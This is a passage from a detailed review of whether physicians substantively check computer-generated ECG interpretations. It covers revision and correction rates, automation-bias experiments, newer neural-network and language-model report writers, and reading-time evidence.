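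But weaker review would probably lower f as well, because a physician who stops looking at tracings may also stop tidying the text. If physicians in 2019–20 had signed 54% of reports unread and treated the rest as they had in 2015–16, the revision rate would have dropped from 47.6% to about 22%. That matches the published figure, and nothing in the yearly rates rules out this explanation.

### Who was reading, and what they bothered to change

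A change in who reads the tracings could produce the whole fall, even if no physician's habits changed. Suppose two physicians read all the tracings, and one edits 70% of reports while the other edits 10%. If the first physician's share of the tracings drops from 63% to 20%, the combined edit rate falls from about 48% to 22%.

Differences that large between physicians are plausible. Chiu and colleagues had to exclude some physicians who altered more than 95% of their reports. Physicians also vary widely in how much they edit clinic notes that AI systems write from recorded conversations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. This is a share of words rather than of reports, but it suggests that how much a physician edits depends partly on temperament.

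Seniority alone would explain only part of the 26-point fall in the revision rate. Replacing a staff with 16 to 23 years of experience with one with less than 15 would lower the overall rate by 17 points, if each group revised reports at its usual rate. Revision rates vary more between individual physicians than between experience groups, so which physicians were on the rota probably matters more than how senior they were.

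The sampling makes this problem worse. The median physician contributed only 177 reports, so a few physicians supplied most of the 9,600 reports from 2015–16. The sample has 41,572 reports from 2023 alone, almost nine times the yearly average for 2015–16. The hospital's ECG volume is unlikely to have grown that much. More likely, the cap of 10,000 reports for each of the eight busiest readers removed a much larger share of reports from some years than from others, which would also change whose habits the yearly rates reflect.

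A change in patient mix looks like a weaker explanation. Rates in general wards and intensive care were within 2 percentage points of each other, so moving patients between those two settings would barely change the overall rate. Pacemakers cause many more errors, but at the New York study's error rates, the share of patients with pacemakers would have to drop by 38 percentage points to produce a 26-point fall.

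Changes in editing habits are a much more plausible explanation, because the Cedars-Sinai revision rate includes rewording. If a department stopped adding a comparison with the previous ECG to every report, or a few busy readers stopped spelling out abbreviations, the rate could fall by many percentage points even if physicians corrected as many errors as before.

Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't account for physician turnover or changing institutional practices, which are probably the most important omissions. A change of readers and less rewording probably explain much of the fall before version 23, but this is a judgment from plausibility, since nobody has published the revision rate for the same physicians over time. Breaking down the 2021–22 reports by physician and version would be especially useful, because versions 22 and 23 were both in heavy use then. If the same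 physicians changed far fewer reports from version 23, and the two versions were used on similar patients, the case that the program had improved would be much stronger.

### Independent tests of the program

Tests that don't rely on physicians' routine edits could show whether programs have become more accurate. Katoh and colleagues date the first attempt at computer interpretation to 1960 and judge that accuracy has gradually improved since, though not enough to satisfy experts. It is hard to establish a trend from the individual studies.

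In *The diagnostic performance of computer programs for the interpretation of electrocardiograms* (1991), Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. The median program classified 69.7% of cases correctly, and the median cardiologist 76.3%. Some diseased hearts produce a normal-looking ECG, and these cases count against both programs and cardiologists, so the median program's 30% error rate doesn't mean a competent reviewer would have changed 30% of its reports.

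More than three decades later, in 2025, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* put the error rate at about 39%. The two studies differed too much for this figure to show that programs had become worse. The 2025 patients were adults who had reported cardiovascular complaints, and their ECGs were interpreted by a Spacelabs device rather than one running 12SL. Trained students read each tracing first, and two cardiologists then checked the readings without seeing the machine's interpretation. The 2025 study therefore compared the program's output with expert readings of the tracing, while Willems and colleagues used the patient's actual disease as the standard.

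The 39% error rate is an average across age groups. The program was wrong for 46.4% of patients aged 60 or over and 31.7% of younger patients. The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent, with 208 incorrect readings in one place and 193 in the analysis of error types. It also cites an earlier study in which the machine misread only 206 of 2,072 tracings, or 10%.

Results vary even more in newer evaluations. The disagreement rate was only 3.3% in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, and 1.4% of those patients needed admission to hospital. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2026) tested an AI tool on 681 patients with a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The tool gave no abnormal diagnosis for 82.2% of them, although manual reading found inverted T waves in 74%.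 At least 56% of the patients must therefore have had inverted T waves but no abnormal diagnosis from the tool.

These error rates come from different patients, machines, reference standards and definitions of an error, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. None of the studies ran successive versions of 12SL on the same tracings, which would show how much of the fall at Cedars-Sinai came from the program.

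### Reports written by neural networks

12SL applies fixed rules, whereas a neural network for reading ECGs learns from tracings paired with past interpretations. Rule-based programs remain the clinical standard for automated ECG reading, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026). But neural networks could change how often physicians edit reports and what those edits mean.

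Kashou and colleagues trained their network on ECGs from a Mayo Clinic archive of nearly 2.5 million. One part of the network extracts features from the signal, and another turns them into a sequence of diagnostic codes that reads like a cardiologist's report. The three electrophysiologists who graded the 12SL and physician reports also graded the network's.

| Share of 500 reports | 12SL | Neural network | Final physician report |
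|---|---|---|---|
| Major edits needed, grader 1 | 14.4% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Major edits needed, grader 2 | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Major edits needed, grader 3 | 9.4% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Major edits needed, average | 13.5% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Minor edits needed, average | 22.7% | 21.3% | 19.5% |

All three graders found the most major errors in the 12SL reports and the fewest in the physicians'. The ranking is less certain for the share of reports that needed no edits. Grader 2 found nearly equal shares, with 65.0% of the 12SL reports, 66.6% of the network's and 65.2% of the physicians' needing none.

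Switching from 12SL to the network would have reduced the share of reports needing any edit from 36.1% to 29.5%, a drop of less than 7 points. The revision rate at Cedars-Sinai fell by 24 points while the hospital kept using 12SL. The hospitals differ, and the edits a grader wants aren't the same as the edits a busy physician makes. Still, if switching to a wholly different kind of program would avoid so few edits, updates to 12SL seem unlikely to explain a drop more than three times as large.

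Chiu and colleagues overstate this result by citing it as evidence from "real-world implementation". The grading took place after the fact, and Kashou and colleagues themselves propose a test in live clinical practice as a next step. Several of them and the Mayo Clinic also had potential financial interests in companies that sell ECG products.

A network trained on reports that physicians have already signed can lower the revision rate without becoming more accurate. It learns their preferred wording, so they have less to rephrase. It may also learn the 12SL errors that they tend to accept, and they will probably accept those again. Kashou and colleagues list this "error-prone" training material among their study's limitations.

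Newer programs have the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2026) describes ECG-GPT, a model that writes a report from a picture of the tracing. The researchers trained it on 2.9 million ECGs from the Yale New Haven system and tested it against reports that cardiologists had confirmed. Accuracy on 26 findings ranged from 93% to 99%, but when a finding is rare, accuracy can be high even if most of the model's positive labels are wrong. Accuracy for acute heart attack was 98.5%, yet the confirmed reports included that diagnosis for only about a quarter of the tracings to which the model gave it. A physician would presumably want to delete the diagnosis from many of the other reports.

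Khunte and colleagues couldn't compare ECG-GPT with the existing program because clinicians had corrected the machine's text "without version control". Researchers also can't calculate a revision rate from an archive that keeps only the corrected text. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026), another model produced the reference labels for two of the test sets, so those scores measure agreement with that model's labels rather than with a fresh reading of the tracing.

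*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared LuminaECG, a small report-writing model, with resident physicians on six diagnoses in 827 tracings. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false findings lower the score, LuminaECG scored 0.840, emergency medicine residents 0.829 and cardiology residents 0.862. The model also scored below a conventional neural network from 2020 that assigns diagnoses without writing a report. In a German set of tracings, LuminaECG found only 50.8% of the urgent abnormalities. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 found about 10% or fewer, though newer models have since replaced some of those tested.

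Models that write fluent prose also make claims that the ECG data don't support, which rule-based programs rarely do. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that both general and medical models often produced well-organised interpretations containing invented findings. *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026) studied models that look up diagnostic criteria and cite them in the report. In 46.8% of the reports from one older model, GPT-4.1-mini, at least one criterion either couldn't be tested with the available measurements or conflicted with them. Limiting the lookup to 14 testable criteria reduced the figure to 13.8%.

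A report like this can reach the right diagnosis for a false reason. It counts towards e only if a competent reviewer should correct the reason as well. Longer reports also give physicians more to change, so if a hospital moved from 12SL's short statements to paragraphs of explanation, its revision rate could jump even if the diagnoses were better. The new rate wouldn't be comparable with the old one.

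### Whether rarer errors make physicians less watchful

If version 23 really is more accurate, it could weaken review, because physicians who rarely find a mistake may start to look less carefully. Psychologists have found something similar in laboratory search tasks, where people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A modest drop in the share of errors that physicians correct could cancel out the benefit of a program update. Suppose the program's error rate halves from 20% to 10%, while the share of errors physicians correct falls from 85% to 70%. The share of all reports left with errors is 3% both before the update (15% of 20%) and after it (30% of 10%). Corrections fall from 17% of reports to 7%, so the hospital's revision rate drops sharply, but patients are no safer. If physicians corrected less than 70% of errors after the update, more errors would reach patients'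 charts than before.

No ECG study appears to have tested whether this happens. Kashou and colleagues suggest workload and fatigue as possible reasons for the major errors left in final reports, but they didn't measure either or examine whether the rarity of errors played a part. The Cedars-Sinai figures don't show whether it happens either, because nobody has re-read the unchanged reports to find out how many were wrong in 2011 or 2023.

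## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The correction rate (s) is the closest measure of substantive review because it shows what physicians do when the machine is wrong. To measure it, researchers typically collect machine reports of one kind, such as every report of atrial fibrillation. Experts re-read the tracings, and the researchers check what the physician did with each incorrect report.

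The share of wrong reports that physicians left uncorrected is an upper limit on the share they rubber-stamped, because a rubber-stamped report keeps its error. If they left 30% uncorrected, they rubber-stamped at most 30%. The true share could be much lower, because some physicians will have studied the tracing and misread it. The limit also applies only to the kind of report that the researchers followed up. A physician may check a report of atrial fibrillation, which often leads to treatment, more carefully than one that reads "normal ECG".

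It also matters whose corrections the researchers counted. The treating physician orders the ECG and may act on it within minutes. The designated over-reader, often a cardiologist who has never met the patient, works through a queue and signs the official reading. Most studies of uncorrected errors are about treating physicians, so they provide little direct evidence about confirmation by over-readers.

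### Treating physicians and false atrial fibrillation

Physicians often treat atrial fibrillation with anticoagulants because it raises the risk of stroke. These drugs reduce clotting and can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can do harm.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-read 2,298 ECGs that a program had labeled atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 patients. The physician who ordered the ECG didn't correct the mistake for 92 of these patients, so the correction rate was 76%, counted by patient rather than by report.

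Because of the uncorrected errors, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. That diagnosis is hard to overturn because a later normal ECG doesn't rule it out.

Anh, Krishnan and Bogun published another paper in 2006 with the same totals, 2,298 machine readings and 442 errors. The two papers also share two authors, so they almost certainly describe one cohort. A literature review that treated them as separate cohorts would count the same machine errors twice.

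Hospital physicians appear to have done better in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). Two cardiologists re-read all 10,279 ECGs, including those the program had not labeled atrial fibrillation, so they could also find cases it had missed. They found 98 false diagnoses and 119 missed ones. The hospital physicians had left only 17 of these 217 errors (7.8%) uncorrected.

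However, Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG produced the right computer reading. The repeat reading may have corrected some errors before any physician noticed them, so the physicians' own correction rate could be lower than 92%. That figure also combines false diagnoses with missed ones. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) cites a correction rate of 85% from the same study, which may refer to the false diagnoses alone.

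### Primary care in southern Sweden

Lindow and colleagues did their own study in Region Kronoberg, where 31 primary care centres share one ECG system. The treating physician interprets the ECG, with no routine second reading by a specialist. The researchers included every adult whose machine report mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm with fast, regular waves in the atria, in the first half of 2016. They kept one ECG per patient, for a total of 988.

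Two experienced readers re-read the tracings, and a third, a heart rhythm specialist, also assessed those the program seemed to have misread. They concluded that the program was wrong in 89 cases (9%): 62 of its 908 reports of fibrillation (7%) and 27 of its 80 reports of flutter (34%).

The records included the primary care physician's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients. Physicians had corrected the machine in 41 of these cases (53%) and accepted its error in 36 (47%). The correction rate across all 89 would be 46% if physicians corrected none of the 12 missing cases and 60% if they corrected all of them. Apart from the missing records, a sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

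In nine cases the physician consulted a cardiologist, who identified the rhythm correctly every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, primary care physicians working alone corrected 32 of 68 errors, or 47%. But a physician who calls a cardiologist because the tracing looks odd has also reviewed the report.

Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need. None had a major bleed, but that is weak reassurance. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on these drugs, which works out to less than one expected bleed a year among 12 patients. Five of the 12 later received a correct ECG diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service.

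A revision rate alone would not have shown how many of the machine's errors reviewers missed. Reviewers corrected 41 of the 988 reports, or about 4%, and perfect reviewers would have changed only 9%.

We can't tell from the 36 accepted errors how many physicians looked at the tracing. Extra beats caused about half of the false readings. They make the pulse irregular, and Lindow and colleagues show one example in which the P waves that rule out fibrillation are small and visible mainly in one chest lead. A primary care physician could study that tracing and still miss them. In another example, movement of the patient's left leg produced waves that the program misread as flutter. Lead I, which is measured between the two arms, shows no such waves, so a physician who checked it would have good reason to doubt the program's reading. Twelve of the 27 tracings falsely read as flutter showed ordinary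 sinus rhythm.

The experts who judged the program presumably knew its diagnosis, since the study included only tracings it had labeled fibrillation or flutter. If they favored that diagnosis on difficult tracings, they would have missed some of the program's errors. The treating physicians probably accepted many of those errors too, so the real correction rate could be lower than 53%.

### Over-readers and the final report

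There is less evidence about over-reading itself. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019), Smith, Rapin and colleagues tested how well a conventional program, Veritas, identified atrial fibrillation before and after a physician's over-read. Physicians corrected only 62% of the program's errors about this rhythm (confidence interval 52% to 71%).

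A neural network called Cardiologs classified 90% of those tracings correctly, so the information needed for the right answer was usually there. The comparison with its competitor somewhat favors Cardiologs, because Smith and colleagues chose tracings on which the competitor had failed.

The Mayo Clinic grading study by Kashou and colleagues covers a wider range of errors. It found major errors in 13.5% of the machine's reports and 6.0% of the final reports. The cardiologists therefore corrected at least 56% of the wrong machine reports, and more if they introduced some of the remaining errors themselves. This minimum is a rough estimate, since it ranges from 36% to 70% depending on which of the three graders' ratings are used.

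Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, written for clinicians, cites research in which fully trained cardiologists read ECGs less accurately when they were given a computer interpretation, because they left its errors uncorrected. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent this, but the Swedish cardiologists' nine correct answers suggest that it helps, at least when someone asks a specialist about a particular tracing.

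| Source | Who reviewed | Machine errors followed up | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Physicians who ordered the ECG | False atrial fibrillation in 382 patients | 76% |
| Bae and colleagues | Physicians who ordered the ECG, sometimes helped by a repeat recording | 217 false or missed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | 92% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care physicians | 77 false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter | 53% |
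| Smith and colleagues | Physicians over-reading the program | Errors about atrial fibrillation | 62% |
| Kashou and colleagues | Cardiologists who signed final reports | Major errors of any kind | At least 56% |

These rates aren't a fair comparison of the groups of physicians, because each group faced different errors. Physicians corrected more than half of the errors in every setting, so wholesale rubber-stamping is unlikely in any of them. But a large share of errors can still get through a physician's review.

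### Experiments with right and wrong advice

To tell automation bias from a lack of skill, researchers need to know how physicians read the same tracings without the computer's report.

Tsai and colleagues tested this in 2003 with 30 internal medicine residents and 23 ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, the ECGs formed two equally difficult sets. One group of residents read the first set without computer interpretations and the second with them, and the other group did the reverse. The percentages below are the shares of ECGs the residents read correctly.

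| | Without the computer's report | With the computer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 53% | 68% |
| Computer wrong | 57% | 48% |

The residents failed on 52% of readings when they had wrong computer advice, and on 43% of readings of the same tracings when they had no advice. Most of their failures therefore reflected limited skill, and about 9 percentage points reflected the computer's influence. An auditor who saw only the 52% figure might have attributed all of these failures to automation bias.

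Correct advice from the computer raised the residents' accuracy by 15 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 9. Residents like these would therefore benefit on average unless the computer was wrong on more than about 62% of tracings. Even at the 39% error rate reported in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, they would gain between 5 and 6 points. Hiding the computer's advice from them would prevent automation bias but probably lower their overall accuracy.

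A larger experiment found a stronger effect. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties at a hospital in Brno read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. One round offered no suggested diagnosis, and another offered a single suggestion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for half of the tracings. Half of the fellows started with the unaided round and half with the single suggestion. The last round offered four suggestions, one of them right.

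Cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of the computer's right suggestions and 30.7% of its wrong ones. The other fellows accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. The difference between the groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Someone who approved suggestions without reading the tracing would have accepted both kinds equally often, so the fellows' answers depended on the tracing. Yet they agreed with about a third of the diagnoses that experienced cardiologists knew to be wrong.

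A fellow who rejects a wrong suggestion could still make a different mistake. Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, report that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" for cardiology and other fellows respectively when the suggestion was wrong. Their analysis covers 9,000 readings under the same three conditions, so it is almost certainly the same experiment. The abstract doesn't give the starting accuracy or specify whether the drops are in percentage points, so they can't be compared with the 9-point drop in the trial by Tsai and colleagues.

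It's hard to say whether the Brno fellows would do better or worse in a real queue. Half of the suggestions were wrong, which may have made them more cautious, and they had no time limit. Both conditions would tend to make them less likely to accept errors than in routine work. But they also had no information about the patient, and a patient's history sometimes shows that a reading is wrong.

Wrong suggestions lowered cardiology fellows' confidence even when they read the tracing correctly. On correct readings, they rated their confidence at 8.40 out of 10 on average if the suggestion was right and 7.76 if it was wrong. Confidence wasn't a good guide to accuracy, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find the errors.

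The fellows did well when given four suggested diagnoses, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines offer several. But the test favored this approach, because one of the four suggestions was always right, whereas a real program could print four wrong ones. Every fellow also did this round last, after seeing the same tracings twice.

The most extreme results come from practising physicians. *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) describes a randomised trial with 40 family physicians and general internists near Minneapolis and St. Paul. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases accompanied by ECGs. According to Lindow and colleagues, computer reports made the physicians faster and more accurate overall. But the computer misread the rhythm on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of physicians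 corrected one error and 10% the other.

Two tracings are too few to give a general correction rate. If both were unusually difficult, most of these physicians might have misread them without the program. The trial still shows that a program can improve average accuracy while most readers accept its mistakes, which an evaluation that reported only the average would not reveal.

### What changes when physicians read the tracing first

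Physicians who write down their own reading first can still change it to be closer to the computer's. In *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*, Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) collected 115 ECGs from patients admitted to a family practice service in Florida. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts interpreted the ECGs knowing only the patient's age and sex. Later they received their own readings back with the computer's report attached, and could revise them.

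The primary care physicians revised 103 of their 230 readings (45%) and the experts revised 90 of 230 (39%). Because some readings changed in more than one way, the primary care physicians made 132 changes in all, of which 119 (90%) brought them closer to the computer. Judged by agreement with the experts, the computer's advice led to 66 changes for the better and 22 for the worse, with no clear effect for the rest.

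The experts' readings are an imperfect standard, though. The two experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings. After they saw the computer's report, 79% of their own changes also moved towards it, so they could have moved closer to each other by accepting the same mistake. Grauer and colleagues had no independent diagnoses to check the readings against, so their figures don't show how accurate readers were when the computer was right and when it was wrong.

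Reading the tracing before the computer's report may have protected physicians against some of the computer's omissions. The computer gave no strong indication of a heart attack in three of the eight tracings that showed a probable or definite acute one. For a 53-year-old woman with an evolving heart attack, it listed only nonspecific abnormalities, while all four physicians had identified an infarct. A physician who saw the computer's text first might have looked less hard. Grauer and colleagues suspect that physicians defend an answer they have already written, and would have agreed with the computer more often if they had seen its report first, as over-readers normally do.

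Physicians can also defer to the machine too little. *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983) used 180 patients whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. Nine readers averaged 54% accuracy alone and 62% after they saw the computer's report, while the program alone was right in 76% of cases. The readers would have done better by copying it every time, so substantive review is not always more accurate than rubber-stamping. Review is valuable when the physician can recognise the machine's errors.

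### Wrong advice that affects treatment but not the reading

Correction rates can miss some of the effect of a machine's error, because a physician may read the ECG correctly and still be influenced by the error. Southern and Arnsten (2009) found that this can happen in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. They gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case and an ECG, and some residents also received an erroneous computer interpretation. The residents then interpreted the ECG and chose a treatment.

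The wrong report had no measurable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who were given it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery, compared with 10% of those who weren't. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing poor blood supply, the shares were 54% and 25%. The computer's text may have made them more certain of a finding they already suspected.

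Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for other tracings. But their result suggests that hospitals can't measure all the harm from machine errors by comparing the original and final text. A treating physician may write the correct interpretation but still let the wrong one influence the choice of treatment. A designated over-reader may also correct the report only after the treating physician has acted on it.

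### Negative consultations

Researchers call it a negative consultation when someone changes a right answer to a wrong one because of the machine's advice. This is the most direct measure of automation bias, because the first answer shows that the person could read the case correctly. The opposite change, when good advice leads someone to correct a wrong answer, is the benefit to weigh against it.

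*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count negative consultations, though it studied pathologists rather than ECG readers. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's prediction beside each image. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. A negative consultation was a case in which the first estimate was right but the AI's prediction and the second estimate were both wrong.

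Rosbach and colleagues divided these cases by all of the AI-assisted estimates, which gave a rate of 7%. The rate is low partly because the denominator includes every case in which the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. In an invented ECG example, physicians read 1,000 tracings with a program's advice. The program is wrong on 200 of them, and the physicians had read 140 of those correctly on their own. With the advice, they switch to the wrong answer on 70. That is 7% of all readings but 50% of the 140 cases in which wrong advice could have replaced a correct reading.

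The choice of denominator matters most when programs improve. If the program in this example were wrong half as often and the physicians behaved the same way, they would switch in about 35 of 70 such cases. The second rate would stay at 50%, but the first would halve to 3.5%, which could look like better judgment.

People also change their answers without advice. Grauer and colleagues cite research in which the same person's readings of the same ECG varied by 10% to 20%. Some apparent negative consultations will therefore be ordinary inconsistency, especially on borderline tracings. A control group that reads every ECG twice without the computer would show how often this happens.

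The residents in the trial by Tsai and colleagues read each tracing only once, so the 9-point drop is a difference between groups and doesn't show how many residents changed their minds, or which ones. The Brno fellows read each tracing both with and without a suggestion, so each fellow's two readings can be compared. But half of them saw the suggestion first, which might have affected their later unaided reading.

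Hospital archives can't show whether the machine's text changed a physician's reading, because the physician sees that text from the start and records no earlier answer. Researchers would need to ask for an unaided reading first, which changes the way the physician works. Otherwise, they can estimate automation bias only by comparing groups or by planting wrong reports among real ones.

### Clinicians who say they ignore the program

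Many clinicians would object that they ignore the computer. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) between December 2023 and April 2024. Eight worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology and five in anaesthesia and critical care, and the rest were general practitioners or junior doctors. Most said they didn't trust current ECG programs, which they called "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous". Several had learned during their training to ignore the printed interpretation. A few used it, but mainly to check a reading they had already made.

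This is evidence that physicians don't generally believe whatever the machine prints. If these clinicians do read the tracing first, wrong advice should affect them less than it affected the people in the experiments. But their own skill would still limit how many of the program's errors they correct. In the trial by Tsai and colleagues, residents who saw no computer report still misread 43% of the tracings that the program got wrong.

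The clinicians' accounts also don't establish what they do, because people can recall only the machine errors they noticed, such as an absurd "acute heart attack" on a healthy patient's tracing. A clinician could therefore sincerely call the program useless while regularly missing its more plausible mistakes.

One junior doctor described seeing "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, at the top of an ECG and not finding it on the tracing. The doctor had learned in medical school not to rely on the computer, but said, "I was terrified." Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues also found that less experienced doctors worried about their own diagnoses when the machine disagreed and didn't feel confident enough to ignore it.

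The researchers recruited NHS clinicians who were available and had relevant experience, not a random sample. They also showed the participants their own alternative ECG algorithm, which was still in development. Clinicians with complaints about current programs may have been more willing to take part. Most of the discussion was about treating patients rather than confirming a long queue of reports. Two interviewees signed off other people's ECGs, and both hoped that future AI would make this easier. One of them, an emergency physician, said, "we are overwhelmed with so many things." Someone with that workload might rely on the machine's text even while distrusting it.

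## How long a reading takes, and what time can show

A physician with a long queue can save time by trusting the machine's text, so unusually short readings might be a sign of rubber-stamping. Reading time is also easier to study than the correction rate, because the reporting software records when the physician signs each report, whereas measuring that rate requires experts to read the tracings again. But an auditor can't call a reading too short without knowing how long a proper review takes, which depends on the reader, the tracing and how much the machine has already written.

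### Cardiologists with and without a computer report

In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) watched 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each. The ECGs formed 40 clinically matched pairs, and one ECG in each pair came with a computer report. The researchers timed the readings, scored them against an expert benchmark, and analyzed 1,745 of the 1,760.

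The computer reports cut reading time by 28% on average. The cardiologists' readings also agreed more closely with the benchmark, and their false-positive rate didn't rise. If the cardiologists had saved time by copying the computer's reports without checking them, the computer's false positives should have appeared in their readings, unless it made very few on these tracings.

These averages don't show what the cardiologists did when the computer was wrong. As in the trial by Hillson and colleagues, the cardiologists could have become more accurate on average and still accepted most of the computer's mistakes.

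It also matters which part of the work became shorter. Suppose a cardiologist reading an ECG unaided spends 35 seconds looking at the tracing and 25 writing up the findings, for a total of 60. If the computer's text cuts the writing to 8 seconds, the total falls by 28%, to 43 seconds, with no change in looking time. The total would also be 43 if the writing still took 25 seconds and the looking fell to 18. Brailer and colleagues found the largest savings on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses. That fits a reduction in writing time fairly well, because those ECGs have the most findings to write up and need the least deliberation.

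The cardiologists presumably knew someone was timing them, and they may have read more carefully than they would have when working alone through a queue of ECGs. The 28% is therefore a better estimate of the time a computer report can save an attentive reader than of the time it saves in routine work.

### The same tracings, read twice

In a much larger experiment, having the computer's report saved 52 seconds per ECG (confidence interval 48 to 56 seconds). Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, had 892 participants read 30 ECGs, each with a short clinical statement, and then read the same 30 in a random order, this time with the computer's report. Participants' accuracy rose by 15.1%, and their confidence rose by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

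All participants read the tracings without the report first, so familiarity may explain part of the time saved. By the second phase, they had seen every tracing and clinical statement and had practised the task 30 times. The narrow confidence interval does not rule this out, because it covers only chance variation. A comparison group that read the tracings twice without the report would have shown how much time a second reading saves by itself. If that group had become 20 seconds faster, the report would account for only 32 of the 52 seconds saved. Brailer and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, although matched tracings can still differ in difficulty.

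Kashou and colleagues' 892 participants included no practising cardiologists, who do much of the over-reading in hospitals. The participants were 259 residents, 191 allied health professionals, 137 medical students, 123 cardiology fellows still in training, 82 nurses, 56 advanced practice providers and 44 primary care physicians. More than half weren't physicians.

An experienced over-reader is unlikely to save 52 seconds per ECG, because many experienced readers spend less than that on the whole reading.

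### What an expert can see in half a minute

Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. *Eye Tracking Dataset for the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Medical Practitioners* (Tahri Sqalli, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022) presents recordings of 63 people who each read ten ECGs on a screen, with 30 seconds per tracing and no information about the patient.

The nine cardiology consultants chose the right diagnosis within half a minute in 88 of 90 readings (97.8%), according to the main analysis of these recordings, *Understanding Cardiology Practitioners’ Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Tahri Sqalli, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022). Cardiology fellows were right 87% of the time, technicians 70%, nurses 63% and medical students 52%.

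The consultants also moved their eyes least. Over all ten tracings, the median consultant made 1,385 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot), compared with 2,829 for the median student. On average, consultants returned about 2.0 times to a lead they had already looked at, and technicians 3.6 times. An auditor who measured diligence by eye movements would rank the least accurate group first. But the median consultant still fixated on each lead between six and seven times per tracing, so 30 seconds is evidently enough for an expert to do more than glance.

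The participants had an easier job than an over-reader has. The ten ECGs showed common conditions, and for each one participants could pick from four suggested diagnoses or write in another. Someone who picks "atrial fibrillation" from a list hasn't necessarily also checked for an old infarct or a long QT interval, and an official report should cover both.

Reading time depends heavily on the task. Bortolotti, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation*, asked two expert cardiologists and six residents to interpret nine ECGs from patients with chest pain, with up to five minutes for each. The experts took 108 seconds on average and the residents 205, and the experts were more accurate. In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model*, which also concerned patients with chest pain, two physicians each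 read 550 ECGs, averaging 24 and 23 seconds per ECG. The study compared them with an AI model at identifying two kinds of heart attack, which probably took less work than a full interpretation. If a hospital flagged every reading shorter than 108 seconds, it would flag nearly all of those two physicians' readings.

On the same task, faster readers tend to be better. In *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research*, Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies with 573 participants and concluded that experts were faster and more accurate than novices. Experts also looked sooner at the leads that mattered most for the diagnosis, while novices' attention was more scattered.

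There is little direct evidence on how quickly an expert can recognise a normal ECG. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, 76 healthcare professionals took an average of 24.7 seconds on a normal tracing, with a standard deviation of 17.1 seconds, so some must have been much faster. Those times include deciding on a diagnosis from scratch, so an over-reader who only has to agree with "normal ECG" could presumably finish sooner.

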